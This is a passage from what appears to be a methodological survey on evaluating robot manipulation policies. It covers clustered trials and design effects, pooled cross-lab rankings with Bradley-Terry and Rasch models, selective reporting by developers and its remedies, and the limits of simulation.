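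Statisticians call such groups clusters, and they measure the loss of information with the design effect. For clusters of m trials each:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of trials = actual number ÷ design effect

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar outcomes are within a cluster. It is 0 if trials from the same cluster are no more alike than trials from different ones, and 1 if every trial in a cluster has the same outcome.

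Suppose a team runs 100 trials over ten days, ten a day, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 100 trials provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. With 70 successes, the Wilson interval widens from 60.4%–78.1% to 53.6%–82.5%. If the team tested each policy on separate days, it would need almost 1,000 trials per policy, instead of 356, to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

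Spreading the trials over more clusters helps. With the same ρ, 20 trials on each of five objects give about as much information as 21 independent trials, but five trials on each of 20 objects give about as much as 56. When comparing policies, a team can also run all of them in every cluster, as the Toyota team did with its bundles. A bad day then lowers every policy's score and has less effect on the differences between policies.

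#### Choosing the unit

The right unit of analysis depends on what the team wants to generalise to. For a claim about a fixed set of objects at one station, individual trials may be adequate. For a claim about household objects in general, the unit should be the object. For a claim about laboratories, it should be the site, because even a thousand trials at one site don't show how much results vary between sites.

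*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) ran each policy three times from each of 2,000 LIBERO scenes. It averaged the three runs from each scene to avoid counting 6,000 runs as 6,000 different starts. It then estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing random samples from the data and recalculating the result.

When scenes were drawn within each task, the new policy's failure rate was 0.12 to 0.82 points lower than the baseline's. When whole tasks were drawn, it was 0.07 to 0.98 points lower, a range about 30% wider. Both ranges show an improvement, but the wider one is the better guide to how the policy might do on other tasks of the same kind.

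The effect of the day or session is harder to estimate because few studies repeat a physical test often enough. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested each policy in two sessions. One policy pushed the correct cube in 2 of 30 trials in one session and 10 of 30 in the other. If its true success rate had stayed the same, a gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the comparison included 24 combinations of policy and task, so one such gap is only weak evidence that the sessions differed. Two sessions are also too few to estimate ρ with any precision.

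#### Continuous runs

When a robot works without resets, each job starts from the state the previous one left behind. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a Holiday Robotics framework for simulating factory work, calculates how the success rate per job affects a run of consecutive jobs. If outcomes are independent, a policy that completes 95% of its jobs will complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time. A policy that completes 99% will do so 82% of the time. But the paper notes that outcomes may depend on one another when the scene carries over from job to job.

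Such dependence can greatly change how many runs are free of failures. A second robot might complete every job in 19 runs out of 20, but jam a part at the start of the remaining run and fail all 20 jobs in it. It would also complete 95% of its jobs, but 95% of its runs would be free of failures. A factory might prefer this robot if an operator can clear the jam quickly, and avoid it if 20 failures in a row would be dangerous. The success rate per job is the same for both robots, so an evaluator should also report the results of whole runs.

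Counting each job as a separate trial also overstates the evidence. In 50 runs of 20 jobs each, the robot that jams would attempt 1,000 jobs. But every job in a run has the same outcome, so ρ is 1, the design effect is 20, and the 1,000 jobs provide only as much evidence as 50 independent trials. Reset-free tests such as ScaleEvals have a milder form of this problem.

### Many comparisons and a single training run

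A benchmark with seven policies, such as ArmnetBench, allows 21 pairwise comparisons. If all seven were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must be below 0.24%. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one would then take about 680 trials per policy instead of 356. Barreiros and colleagues applied this correction to the policies they compared on each task but not across tasks, so a surprising result on one task is less certain than their overall result.

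Choosing the best of several versions causes a similar problem. During training, developers save copies of a policy, called checkpoints. Jiang and colleagues deliberately tested several checkpoints of their own small policy on LIBERO and kept the one with the highest score on each set of tasks. The policy averaged 97.6% this way, compared with 95.1% for the checkpoints from the end of training. Some of the gain may reflect better checkpoints, but some is probably luck in the test trials. A team can remove the luck by choosing a checkpoint on one set of trials and reporting its score on another.

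Training also involves chance. A random seed determines details such as the order of the training examples, so training the same design with a different seed produces a somewhat different policy. In *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models*, the new method improved results on one group of tasks with all three seeds, but the gain was significant with only one seed. The Toyota study's intervals apply to the particular policies the team trained, because training and testing many more would have been very expensive.

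A claim that one training method is better than another needs several training runs per method, with the training run as the unit of analysis. An assessor checking whether a released model is safe to connect to a robot does not need to retrain it, because people will use that particular model.

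## Comparing systems across different laboratories

Copied kits and central test sites are meant to remove differences between laboratories. Another approach is to let laboratories differ and compare policies only within each one. An operator runs two policies one after the other on the same robot, with the same objects in the same places, and records which did better. Poor lighting or a worn gripper then affects both policies, so the comparison can be fair even if neither success rate would hold elsewhere. Pooling comparisons from many laboratories shows which policies tend to do better across a range of conditions.

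### Pooling local rankings in RB2

Dasari and colleagues built RB2 around this idea because they consider it meaningless to compare raw scores from different laboratories. The benchmark has four tasks (pouring, scooping, unzipping a lunchbox and fitting a block into a hole) and supplies code for several baseline methods. A laboratory with a new method runs both that method and the baselines on its own robot, then ranks them all. Two methods tie unless a statistical test finds a significant difference.

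RB2 combines the local rankings using the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each method a positive number called its worth. A method's chance of ranking first is its share of the total worth. The same rule is then applied to the remaining methods for second place, and so on. If methods A, B and C have worths of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. RB2 uses the worths that make the submitted rankings most likely.

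The rankings can be incomplete, so a laboratory may compare its method with only the top three baselines. The method joins the global ranking once another research group confirms the result.

Dasari and colleagues tested five methods in two laboratories with the same type of arm but different cameras and mountings. The simplest method, which plans the whole movement from the first picture, came first or joint first on every task in both laboratories. A reinforcement-learning method always came last. The order in between was less stable. On the zipping task, one laboratory ranked the four methods above the reinforcement-learning method from first to fourth, while the other found no significant difference among them.

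The pooled ranking for zipping is also hard to justify. It places the method BC-Closed behind BC-LSTM, although one laboratory ranked BC-Closed higher and the other ranked the two equal. With only two laboratories, pooling added little to the local rankings.

### RoboArena

In RB2, a laboratory has to retrain every policy for its own setup and for each task, which limits how many tasks and sites the benchmark can cover. By 2025, some policies could follow instructions in unfamiliar rooms without retraining, so many laboratories could test exactly the same policy. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such policies at seven academic institutions. Every site used the DROID setup, a Franka arm on a movable table with a camera on the wrist and at least one beside the robot.

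Each comparison had four steps:

1. The evaluator asked a central server for two policies. The server picked them at random and supplied network addresses instead of names.
2. The evaluator arranged any scene and wrote any instruction.
3. The evaluator ran both policies back to back, matching the initial conditions closely, until the robot finished or time ran out.
4. The evaluator gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained the choice.

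Letting evaluators choose the tasks produced tests that a fixed list might have left out. One evaluator told the robot to do nothing, but it moved when running the policy π0-FAST-DROID, according to an AI-generated summary of the trials.

In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores, usually because the evaluator had noticed something the scores left out. In one case, both policies put a cup on the table, but one then returned to its starting pose while the other kept grabbing at the cup. A ranking based on preferences therefore combines success with qualities such as speed and smoothness.

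#### Comparing the pooled ranking with an oracle

Atreya and colleagues collected 612 blinded comparisons. To check whether these ranked the policies correctly, they built a more complete ranking, which they call the oracle. After each comparison, the evaluator ran the other five policies on the same task and scored them too, so all seven policies attempted all 612 tasks, or 4,284 trials in total. They then ranked the policies by average progress score to produce the oracle.

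The researchers then compared the oracle with two rankings that required less testing. The pooled ranking used only the 612 blinded comparisons, while the other came from a conventional test with 17 standard tasks and 44 trials per policy. The pooled ranking matched the oracle more closely, even with a similar number of trials. About 100 comparisons, or 200 trials, were enough for a good match.

This is evidence that variety matters more than tight control when ranking general-purpose policies. But the oracle favours the pooled ranking because it uses the same tasks, scenes and evaluators, and 1,224 of its 4,284 trials are the blinded comparisons. The conventional test used different tasks, so it would probably have matched the oracle less well even if both methods were equally sound. A fairer test would use an oracle built from new tasks at sites that supplied none of the comparisons.

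#### Missing intervals and trial counts

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises RoboArena for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The criticism about intervals is correct. Atreya and colleagues write that the pooled rankings correlate "significantly better" with the oracle, but their text gives no interval or p-value. Each correlation is based on only seven policies, so even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.99.

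The criticism about trial counts is partly right. The design implies that the oracle rests on 612 trials per policy, but the paper does not state how many of the blinded comparisons each policy took part in. With random assignment, each policy would take part in about 175 comparisons, and each of the 21 possible pairs would be compared about 29 times. If one policy won 17 of 29 comparisons with another, the 95% interval for its true share of wins would be 41% to 74%.

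#### Relying on volunteers

The network has since grown. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 sessions and 10,783 trials in the data released in July 2026. A team earns a credit for each comparison it runs and can spend that credit on a comparison involving its own policy.

The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered but often left assigned comparisons unfinished, which it treats as a form of benchmark hacking. Blinding gives limited protection against this because developers host their own policies and could notice when one is running. The leaderboard now marks policies that have few trials.

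### Turning comparisons into ratings

A pooled ranking needs a way to compare policies that rarely or never met. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability, θ. The probability that policy A beats policy B depends only on the gap between their abilities:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

Suppose A wins 30 of 40 comparisons with B, and B wins 24 of 36 with C. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so the gap between them is ln 3 = 1.10. B's odds against C are 2 to 1, so that gap is ln 2 = 0.69. The gap between A and C is therefore 1.79, even though they never met, and:

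P(A beats C) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.79) = 86%

This works only if the policies differ along a single scale. If A is good at folding and C at opening drawers, the 86% figure could be badly wrong for drawers. The basic model also leaves out task difficulty, which matters because two policies are hard to tell apart on a task that both nearly always fail.

Atreya and colleagues extended the model to address both problems. Their version sorts the comparisons into hidden groups of varying difficulty and adjusts each policy's estimated ability up or down within each group. It matched the oracle more closely than any other ranking method they tried. But with their default of 60 groups, it must estimate 420 of these adjustments from 612 comparisons, so it depends heavily on a penalty that keeps them small.

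#### Adjusting for difficulty in RoboColosseum

In RoboColosseum's Open Track, Nguyen and colleagues use the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed for intelligence and attainment tests. It predicts whether each policy succeeds, using the policy's ability θ and the task's difficulty β:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The table shows the predictions for policy A, with an ability of 1, and policy B, with an ability of 0.

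| | Medium task (β = 0) | Hard task (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 73% | 12% |
| B succeeds | 50% | 5% |
| Only A succeeds | 37% | 11% |
| Only B succeeds | 13% | 4% |
| Both succeed or both fail | 50% | 84% |

When only one policy succeeds, the odds that it is A are 2.7 to 1 on both the medium and the hard task, but the hard task produces many more ties. If a tie counts as half a win, A gets 62% of the points on the medium task and 54% on the hard one, so A would look only slightly better than B if most tasks were hard. In the Rasch model, task difficulty can account for the extra ties.

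To do this, the model has to estimate how difficult each task is. The operator rates the task from 1 to 10, and the model starts from the typical difficulty of tasks with that rating, then adjusts this estimate based on the results. If both policies succeed, the task was probably easier than is typical for its rating.

The model relies heavily on the ratings because each of the 5,699 comparisons had its own task, leaving only two trials to adjust the estimate for each task. The operator records the rating along with the results. After watching two robots fail, the operator may rate the task as harder than they would have beforehand, so the rating may partly reflect the result.

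### The Open Track results

Nguyen and colleagues ran the 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October 2026. The sites included homes, offices, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. Unlike RoboArena, the project employed full-time operators. It compared five VLAs with three general language models, none of which had been trained on the specific tasks.

The published rankings cover three robots: the low-cost SO-101, the Franka arm and the two-armed Bimanual-YAM. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating on the Franka, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the other two. In 901 comparisons between a language model and a VLA, the language model made more progress in 394 and the VLA in 265, with 242 ties. On average, Opus 5.5 made 12.1 percentage points more progress than the VLAs it was compared with, and Astra made 11.0 points more. Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points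 less.

These results apply to a particular control interface, in which the language models specified joint positions and had at most 30 calls per trial. Astra had done much better with hand positions than with joint angles on BEHAVIOR-1K, so another interface might have changed the ranking. Operators may also have recognised the language models by their pauses, which would weaken the blinding in those 901 comparisons.

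#### Choosing the next comparison

RoboColosseum saves trials by choosing which policies to compare next, a method that Nguyen and colleagues call active matchmaking. After some initial comparisons, the system favours pairs for which one more result should reduce the uncertainty most. It selects each pair with a probability proportional to:

√(V ÷ n) − √(V ÷ (n + 1))

Here V is the estimated variance for that pair and n is the number of comparisons so far. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 10 comparisons and the other has 100, the system is about 30 times as likely to choose the less tested pair.

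In the researchers' analysis, this method needed 400 to 500 comparisons to agree with the full ranking on about 90% of pairs, while choosing pairs evenly took about 1,000. However, the method makes a policy's raw win rate harder to interpret, because some policies meet stronger opponents than others. Readers have to rely on the model to correct for differences in opponent strength.

### How stable the rankings are

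Nguyen and colleagues tested the rankings by repeatedly dividing the sites into two random halves and ranking the systems in each. On the Franka and Bimanual-YAM, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs of systems. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so the rankings disagreed on about four. On the SO-101, they agreed on only 59%, when chance alone would give 50%.

This is the strongest of the project's stability tests because the two halves share no sites. It somewhat understates the reliability of the full ranking, which uses twice as much data as either half. Still, the SO-101 ranking is too unstable to support a choice between most of the systems. The test cannot distinguish between three possible causes: too few decisive comparisons, systems of similar ability, and real differences between sites.

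The team also measured how many comparisons it takes to recover the full ranking, this time combining all the robots. Random subsets of about 1,123 comparisons agreed with the full ranking on 90% of pairs of systems on average, and subsets of about 4,755 agreed on 95%. This agreement is inflated because the full ranking is based on data that includes every subset. A subset of 4,755 is 83% of the data, and agreement has to reach 100% when the subset includes everything. Subsets of 4,755 still reversed more than one pair on average, which suggests that some neighbouring systems are nearly equal.

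#### Rankings on different robots

A ranking may also fail to carry over to another robot. In RoboColosseum's Fine-tune Track, the rankings by average progress were as follows.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Bimanual-YAM | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| MolmoAct2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| G0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

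Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. Here it is 0.24. Four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so the table contains no evidence of agreement, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as weak agreement.

The humanoid results partly explain this, since no policy completed a task on that robot. Without the humanoid, W rises to 0.51. Three unrelated rankings would average 0.33, and with only five policies the difference could easily be due to chance. The robots also had different tasks, so the changes in ranking do not show that a policy's strength depends on the robot's body.

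The Open Track and the Fine-tune Track also ranked the policies differently. Across three robots, the tracks agreed on which of two VLAs was better in 13 of 30 pairwise comparisons among five VLAs, slightly fewer than the 15 expected by chance. On the Franka, π0.5 was the weakest VLA in the Open Track but the strongest after fine-tuning. The two tracks used different tasks and differently trained versions of each policy. A buyer who plans to fine-tune a policy for one job should therefore not choose it from a ranking of policies tested without fine-tuning, or vice versa.

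### What a ranking cannot supply

A policy can rank near the top and still fail most of the time. MolmoAct2 was the best VLA in all six of the Open Track's task categories, and Nguyen and colleagues estimate that it would earn 58% to 77% of the points against an average system. But it succeeded in only 6% to 13% of its trials, and no system exceeded 13% in any category.

Bradley-Terry ratings don't measure how capable policies are in absolute terms, because they depend only on the gaps between policies. If every policy's ability fell by the same amount, the predicted result of every comparison would stay the same. A success-based model such as Rasch can turn ratings into success rates, but only for tasks of known difficulty. With the gap of 1.79 from the earlier example, A's odds of success are six times C's. A would therefore succeed about 6% of the time on a task where C succeeds 1% of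 the time, and about 98% of the time on one where C succeeds 90% of the time.

A safety threshold needs an absolute rate under stated conditions, such as dropping a glass at most once in 100 trips across a furnished room. The average success rate from a pooled test is a poor substitute because it depends on which tasks the operators chose. In the Open Track, systems succeeded in 30.7% of trials on tasks rated 1 to 4 and in 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. With the same policies, a different mix of tasks could produce almost any average between those figures.

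Free choice of tasks also makes it hard to find out why a policy fails, since the lighting, objects and camera positions may all change at once. Atreya and colleagues therefore see RoboArena as a complement to smaller, controlled tests. A regulator could use a pooled ranking to choose which systems to examine, then measure their failure rates at several sites on a specified task under specified conditions.

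## Preventing selected trials and unreported failures

A measured failure rate is useful to a regulator only if the developer has published all the trials. A developer can run each trial correctly and still mislead readers by leaving some out. This can be unintentional. A team that repeats a run after a glitch, or posts only the attempt that went well, may believe it is showing the robot's normal behaviour.

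### How favourable results get selected

Suppose a policy succeeds 30% of the time and its developers film ten independent attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so the developers have a 97% chance of getting at least one success to show. With 50 attempts, even a policy that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one.

Reporting only the tasks with the best results can also inflate a success rate. If a policy's true success rate is 50% on each of 20 tasks and the team runs ten trials of each, the five highest-scoring tasks will average about 69%. A paper that reported only those five would overstate the policy's success rate even if all its numbers were accurate. Selecting objects, camera angles or instructions in this way has the same effect, as does keeping the best of several checkpoints, which Jiang and colleagues did deliberately in their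 audit.

Once testing has begun, the team decides which runs are invalid and when to stop. If 10 of 20 trials succeed and the team then discards four of the failures as invalid, the reported success rate rises from 50% to 62.5%. Stopping as soon as the results look good also tends to inflate the rate.

A team can even choose its measure of success after seeing the results. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four VLAs on a Franka arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Three of the policies each came first on a different measure, so the developers of any of the three could have truthfully claimed a win. GR00T N1.6 placed the largest share of items within 30 seconds, with 51% against 47% for π0.5 and 44% for ACT. π0.5 had the highest average speed relative to a person, very slightly ahead of GR00T. ACT had the highest chance of placing an item faster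 than a person would.

### What robot-learning papers leave out

In 2024, Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote that robot-learning papers commonly report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the initial conditions or the success criterion. They also wrote that few papers describe the failures or analyse the results statistically. They did not count how many papers had each fault, so there is no baseline for measuring later progress.

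They ask authors to state four things about every experiment:

1. What counts as success, both for the whole task and for its subgoals.
2. How many trials took place in each condition, in addition to the percentages.
3. When the trials took place, and whether the policies took turns within one session or ran on different days.
4. What the initial conditions were, and whether they were meant to resemble the training data or differ from it.

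They also ask for a statistical analysis and a description of common and surprising failures. In one of their experiments, two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. The first failed mostly because it could not grasp the bar or dropped it early. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. That difference might matter a great deal to someone working beside the robot.

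Later surveys show little sign that reporting has changed. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 well-known papers on VLAs and similar policies and found that most used 10 to 20 trials per condition. None reported confidence intervals or paired tests. Five of the 13, including the papers on π0.5 and GR00T N1, appeared after Kress-Gazit and colleagues published their advice. The Toyota study was the only exception Arkhangelskiy found.

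Reporting on robot hands is also incomplete. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that 98 of 113 papers state a success criterion, but no two state the same one. Only 70 give the number of trials behind a reported rate. These counts are lower bounds because the survey may have missed details.

The survey also compared papers with their released code. In eight cases, a value in the code differed from the one in the paper. One paper, for example, describes a training reward that penalises errors in an object's rotation, but the released code sets that error to zero. Someone who reruns the released code may therefore be testing a different method from the one in the paper. A mismatch does not show that the published results are wrong, because code often changes after publication.

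### Independent tests of published policies

When a developer releases a policy, other people can choose the test tasks. In 2025, *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, described more than 300 trials of π0. The testers used a version that the developer, Physical Intelligence, had adapted to a Franka arm with a side camera and a wrist camera. In a mock kitchen, they improvised tasks, moved the cameras and looked for edge cases.

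The policy's average progress was 42.3%. *Household Help*, an article about π0, reports an average of about 80% in the developer's own tests. The gap is a reason not to expect 80% in an unfamiliar kitchen. It does not show that the developer exaggerated, because the two figures come from different tasks and setups, and the Pennsylvania group was deliberately looking for weaknesses.

The wording of an instruction could determine whether the robot succeeded. It always closed the toy toilet on the table when told to "close the white lid of the toilet", but wandered aimlessly and never succeeded when told to "close the toilet". A developer who tries several phrasings and films only the one that works would hide this weakness.

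The Pennsylvania test also has reporting problems. GRASP Lab describes three trials for each task with objects from the YCB set, but reports a success rate of 58.3% for one instruction, which requires at least 12 trials. Four of the seven task categories have the same 24% success rate, and two of those have identical progress scores, which may be a copying error. A list of individual trials would resolve both questions. The group calls the exercise a "vibe check" and labels its showcase videos cherry-picked.

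π0.5, a newer policy from the same developer, has been through more tests.

| Who tested π0.5 | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | Its own tasks, familiar objects | 83% |
| Physical Intelligence | Its own tasks, unfamiliar objects | 94% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five tasks on two YAM arms | 93.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five tasks on a Franka arm | 84.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five tasks on an SO-101 arm | 77.6% |
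| Nguyen and colleagues | Five tasks on a G1 humanoid | 0% |
| Arkhangelskiy | Moving items between bins | 47% of items within 30 seconds |
| Chen and colleagues | 18 tasks on two-armed robots | 12.8% |

Some outside results match the developer's figures, so those figures are believable for tasks of similar difficulty. But the outside results range from 0% to 93.6%, and whoever chooses the tasks largely determines where in that range a policy falls. The bin test also measured time per item, which success rates leave out, and even the best policies took about seven times as long as a person controlling the same robot.

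Outside testers can also underrate a policy if they train it badly. Arkhangelskiy used each developer's default training settings and notes that tuning them could change the ranking.

### Demonstration videos

A video may not show who is controlling the robot. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt. An operator's hand was briefly visible at the edge of the picture, and Musk wrote in a follow-up post that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously.

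Editing can also hide how slow a robot is. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a real humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run computing. Cutting out those pauses would shorten an hour-long attempt to a six-minute clip, even if every movement played at normal speed.

If a robot acted autonomously, one successful demonstration shows that its policy can sometimes do the task under those conditions. A developer can fairly say the video was meant only to show this, but viewers learn almost nothing from it about how often the policy succeeds. If a person was steering the robot, the video shows only what the robot's body can do.

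Some developers address these concerns. According to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*, Physical Intelligence says that all the videos in its "Robot Olympics", a set of household challenges such as washing a greasy frying pan, show autonomous robots. That statement covers who controlled the robots but not how many attempts each video took. The company's π0 videos also included mistakes, such as a robot overfilling an egg carton and trying to force it shut.

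Failures are harder to edit out of public competitions, but these events often test a narrow skill. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than the human world record. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University points out that a running track is predictable, unlike a pile of laundry. Fung suggests asking whether a robot can handle an unfamiliar object, recover from its own mistakes, and work for long periods without help.

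### Remedies and their limits

#### Registering a plan

Before testing, a team can publish a dated plan, called a pre-registration, that lists the tasks, objects, checkpoint, number of trials, rules for discarding trials and main measure of success. Readers can then compare the plan with the results, which makes it hard for the team to quietly change the tasks or the measure. But the team can still run pilot trials first and register only the tasks that went well.

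A plan also has to allow for things going wrong. In RoboColosseum, Nguyen and colleagues first trained GR00T N1.7 with settings that made it give the same output regardless of its input, so they changed the settings. The change was sensible and they disclose it, but a competing policy whose first settings were mediocre might not be retrained. A registered plan could state in advance when a policy qualifies for retraining, and the team could publish any later changes with their dates.

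A team can generate test scenes at random instead of choosing the layouts itself. Gläßer and colleagues ran 568 trials on doors and drawers laid out from random seeds. Random generation guards against favourable layouts only if the team cannot pick the seeds after seeing the results. Someone outside the team could announce the seeds once the policy is final.

#### Fixed rules for discarding trials

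A good exclusion rule applies to every policy, whether or not the result is welcome. For example, the simulation study *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) excludes any success recorded in under one second. Five of the benchmark's 200 scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. Without the rule, a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%.

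The researchers also watched a recording of every success before counting it. Because they didn't recheck failures, their corrections could only lower the score. That is cautious when a team is testing its own product, but it would be wrong in a test of whether a robot can do something dangerous, because it could understate the robot's ability.

Technical interruptions are harder to handle. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), a study of how mirrors confuse robots, does not count them as failures in its trials with the language model Astra. If the team accepts a recovered run, that run replaces the interrupted one, so repeat attempts do not add to the total number of trials. Someone still has to decide which recoveries to accept, ideally without knowing whether each run succeeded.

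#### Blinding and random order

In Arkhangelskiy's tests, a scheduler chose the next policy at random. The operator did not know which policy was running and could intervene only to stop an unsafe run.

Arkhangelskiy considers this the most useful part of the protocol because small changes in the setup had large effects. GR00T's completion rate differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and a bin were on the same side of the robot or on opposite sides. This difference was larger than the gap between GR00T and π0.5, so testing each policy in a separate session with a different arrangement could have reversed their ranking.

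Neither safeguard prevents selective reporting after testing. A team can run a perfectly blinded experiment and then publish results only for the tasks on which its policy outperformed the alternatives.

#### Outside operators

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the people who record a robot's training demonstrations not evaluate it, because they have learned how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds. They also suggest that the person who designs a behaviour write its success criterion and leave the scoring to someone else. If the scorer cannot apply the criterion, its wording is probably too vague.

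Full independence is difficult in a small field. RoboColosseum hired up to 30 full-time operators, but five of its authors also helped develop MolmoAct2, one of the policies tested. For two of the three robots in the Open Track, the VLAs trained on data from the MolmoAct2 project. Blinding makes it unlikely that operators favoured MolmoAct2, the best VLA in that track's task categories, but it cannot remove any advantage from the training data.

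The Pennsylvania group also had a link to the developer. Karl Pertsch of Physical Intelligence commented on an early draft of the group's report and is an author of RoboArena, which ranks the company's policies. Readers should know about such links, though they do not invalidate a test.

#### Uncut video

An uncut video is more convincing if it shows several attempts in a row, with the operator and a clock in view. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time would complete five consecutive attempts in only about one of every 400 five-attempt videos. But a team that recorded 100 of these videos would have a 22% chance of getting at least one with five successes, so it also has to publish how many it recorded. Registering each trial as it starts, as ManipulationNet does, is one way to make that number checkable.

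#### Publishing every trial

Releasing every trial is the strongest remedy for selective reporting because it lets readers rescore the trials and apply a different measure. Kress-Gazit and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers seldom released evaluation data, although many shared training data. Training demonstrations usually record a person steering the robot, so they don't show how the policy fails.

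RoboColosseum has released its training demonstrations. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the project's partners also plan to publish every evaluation trial, including the failures. O'Shei argues that the failures would be valuable for training because robots rarely get examples of how to recover when something slips or catches. As of early November 2026, publishing the trials was still only a plan, but the project had already used other safeguards, including blinded comparisons in its Open Track. In its Fine-tune Track, it fixed the tasks and scoring criteria and tested each policy's final checkpoint instead of choosing the best one. Nguyen and colleagues do not describe a plan registered before testing.

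Other projects have published more. Arkhangelskiy has published video, robot data and event annotations for every trial. RoboArena's July 2026 release, which Claru catalogues, includes video, success scores and evaluators' written feedback.

Even a large release can be incomplete, and readers can't tell from the files alone whether any trials are missing. RoboArena's volunteers, for instance, often abandoned comparisons that the system had assigned to them. If testers number each trial before it begins and account for every number afterwards, readers can at least see when a trial is missing.

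Armnet, an online service that runs submitted policies on a pair of SO-101 arms, makes it harder for developers to report only a lucky run. It scores each trial automatically and adds repeat runs to the policy's existing record. Its leaderboard also uses the lower limit of the confidence interval, which rewards larger samples. With Wilson intervals, 80 successes in 100 trials give a lower limit of 71%, while 9 successes in 10 trials give only 60%. But a developer could still submit several nearly identical policies under different names and advertise only the best performer.

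## Extending physical trials with simulation

Even a complete record of physical trials usually contains few trials. A simulator, which calculates how a robot and the objects around it move and generates the images its cameras would see, can add thousands more at little cost. Simulated trials are useful only if they predict what happens on a real robot, and a team needs real trials to check that.

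### What a simulator offers

Simulated trials need no operator. Chen and colleagues ran π0.5 through 1.64 million simulated steps of RoboDojo in about seven hours on eight graphics cards. Two or three real robots working without a break at RoboDojo's 25 steps a second could complete as many steps in that time, but people would have to reset the robots' tables thousands of times.

A simulator can also restore a starting scene exactly, because the scene is a list of numbers, and this makes results nearly repeatable. When Chen and colleagues ran three policies on three graphics cards of the same model, the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points.

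Because simulation software tracks every object, it can record mistakes that a success rate leaves out. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark, automatically logs when a robot grasps the wrong object or hits something while completing a task.

Researchers build household safety benchmarks in simulation partly because a simulated robot can drop a knife beside a person without hurting anyone.

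### What simulators get wrong

Contact is especially hard to simulate because the equations of motion change abruptly when a finger makes or breaks contact with an object. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a study of contact solvers which concluded that every existing method sacrifices some accuracy, robustness or efficiency.

These errors can determine whether a trial counts as a success. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) describes a case in which a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. The physics engine wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall and removed the overlap in a single four-millisecond step. The can shot out at 22 metres a second, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

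Contact errors of this kind occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, but in only 12 of its 146 failures on the benchmark's other 45 tasks.

The errors can also affect which policy scores higher. On the five container tasks, a policy called HyVLA led LingBot-VA by 90.0% to 83.1%. If the evaluator excludes every trial with a contact error, LingBot-VA leads by 98.0% to 95.6%. Neither comparison is fully fair, because the first counts the engine's errors against the policy and the second leaves out trials that may have been harder than the rest. Repairing the engine is better. After the researchers changed one threshold in the engine's collision detection, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials, up from 89, and no objects flew out.

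Other simulation errors are less dramatic. Developers often guess an object's friction from its material. Many simulated tests avoid cloth and other soft objects because they change shape when handled. Simulated images may have the wrong shadows or textures, which matters because policies are sensitive to appearance. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which changes in lighting and camera position cut success rates by 30% to 50%. Timing also differs because real motors respond with a delay.

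### SIMPLER

A simulator can be useful without being a perfect copy of reality. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMPLER, built to test policies trained on real robot data, and focuses on two differences between simulation and reality.

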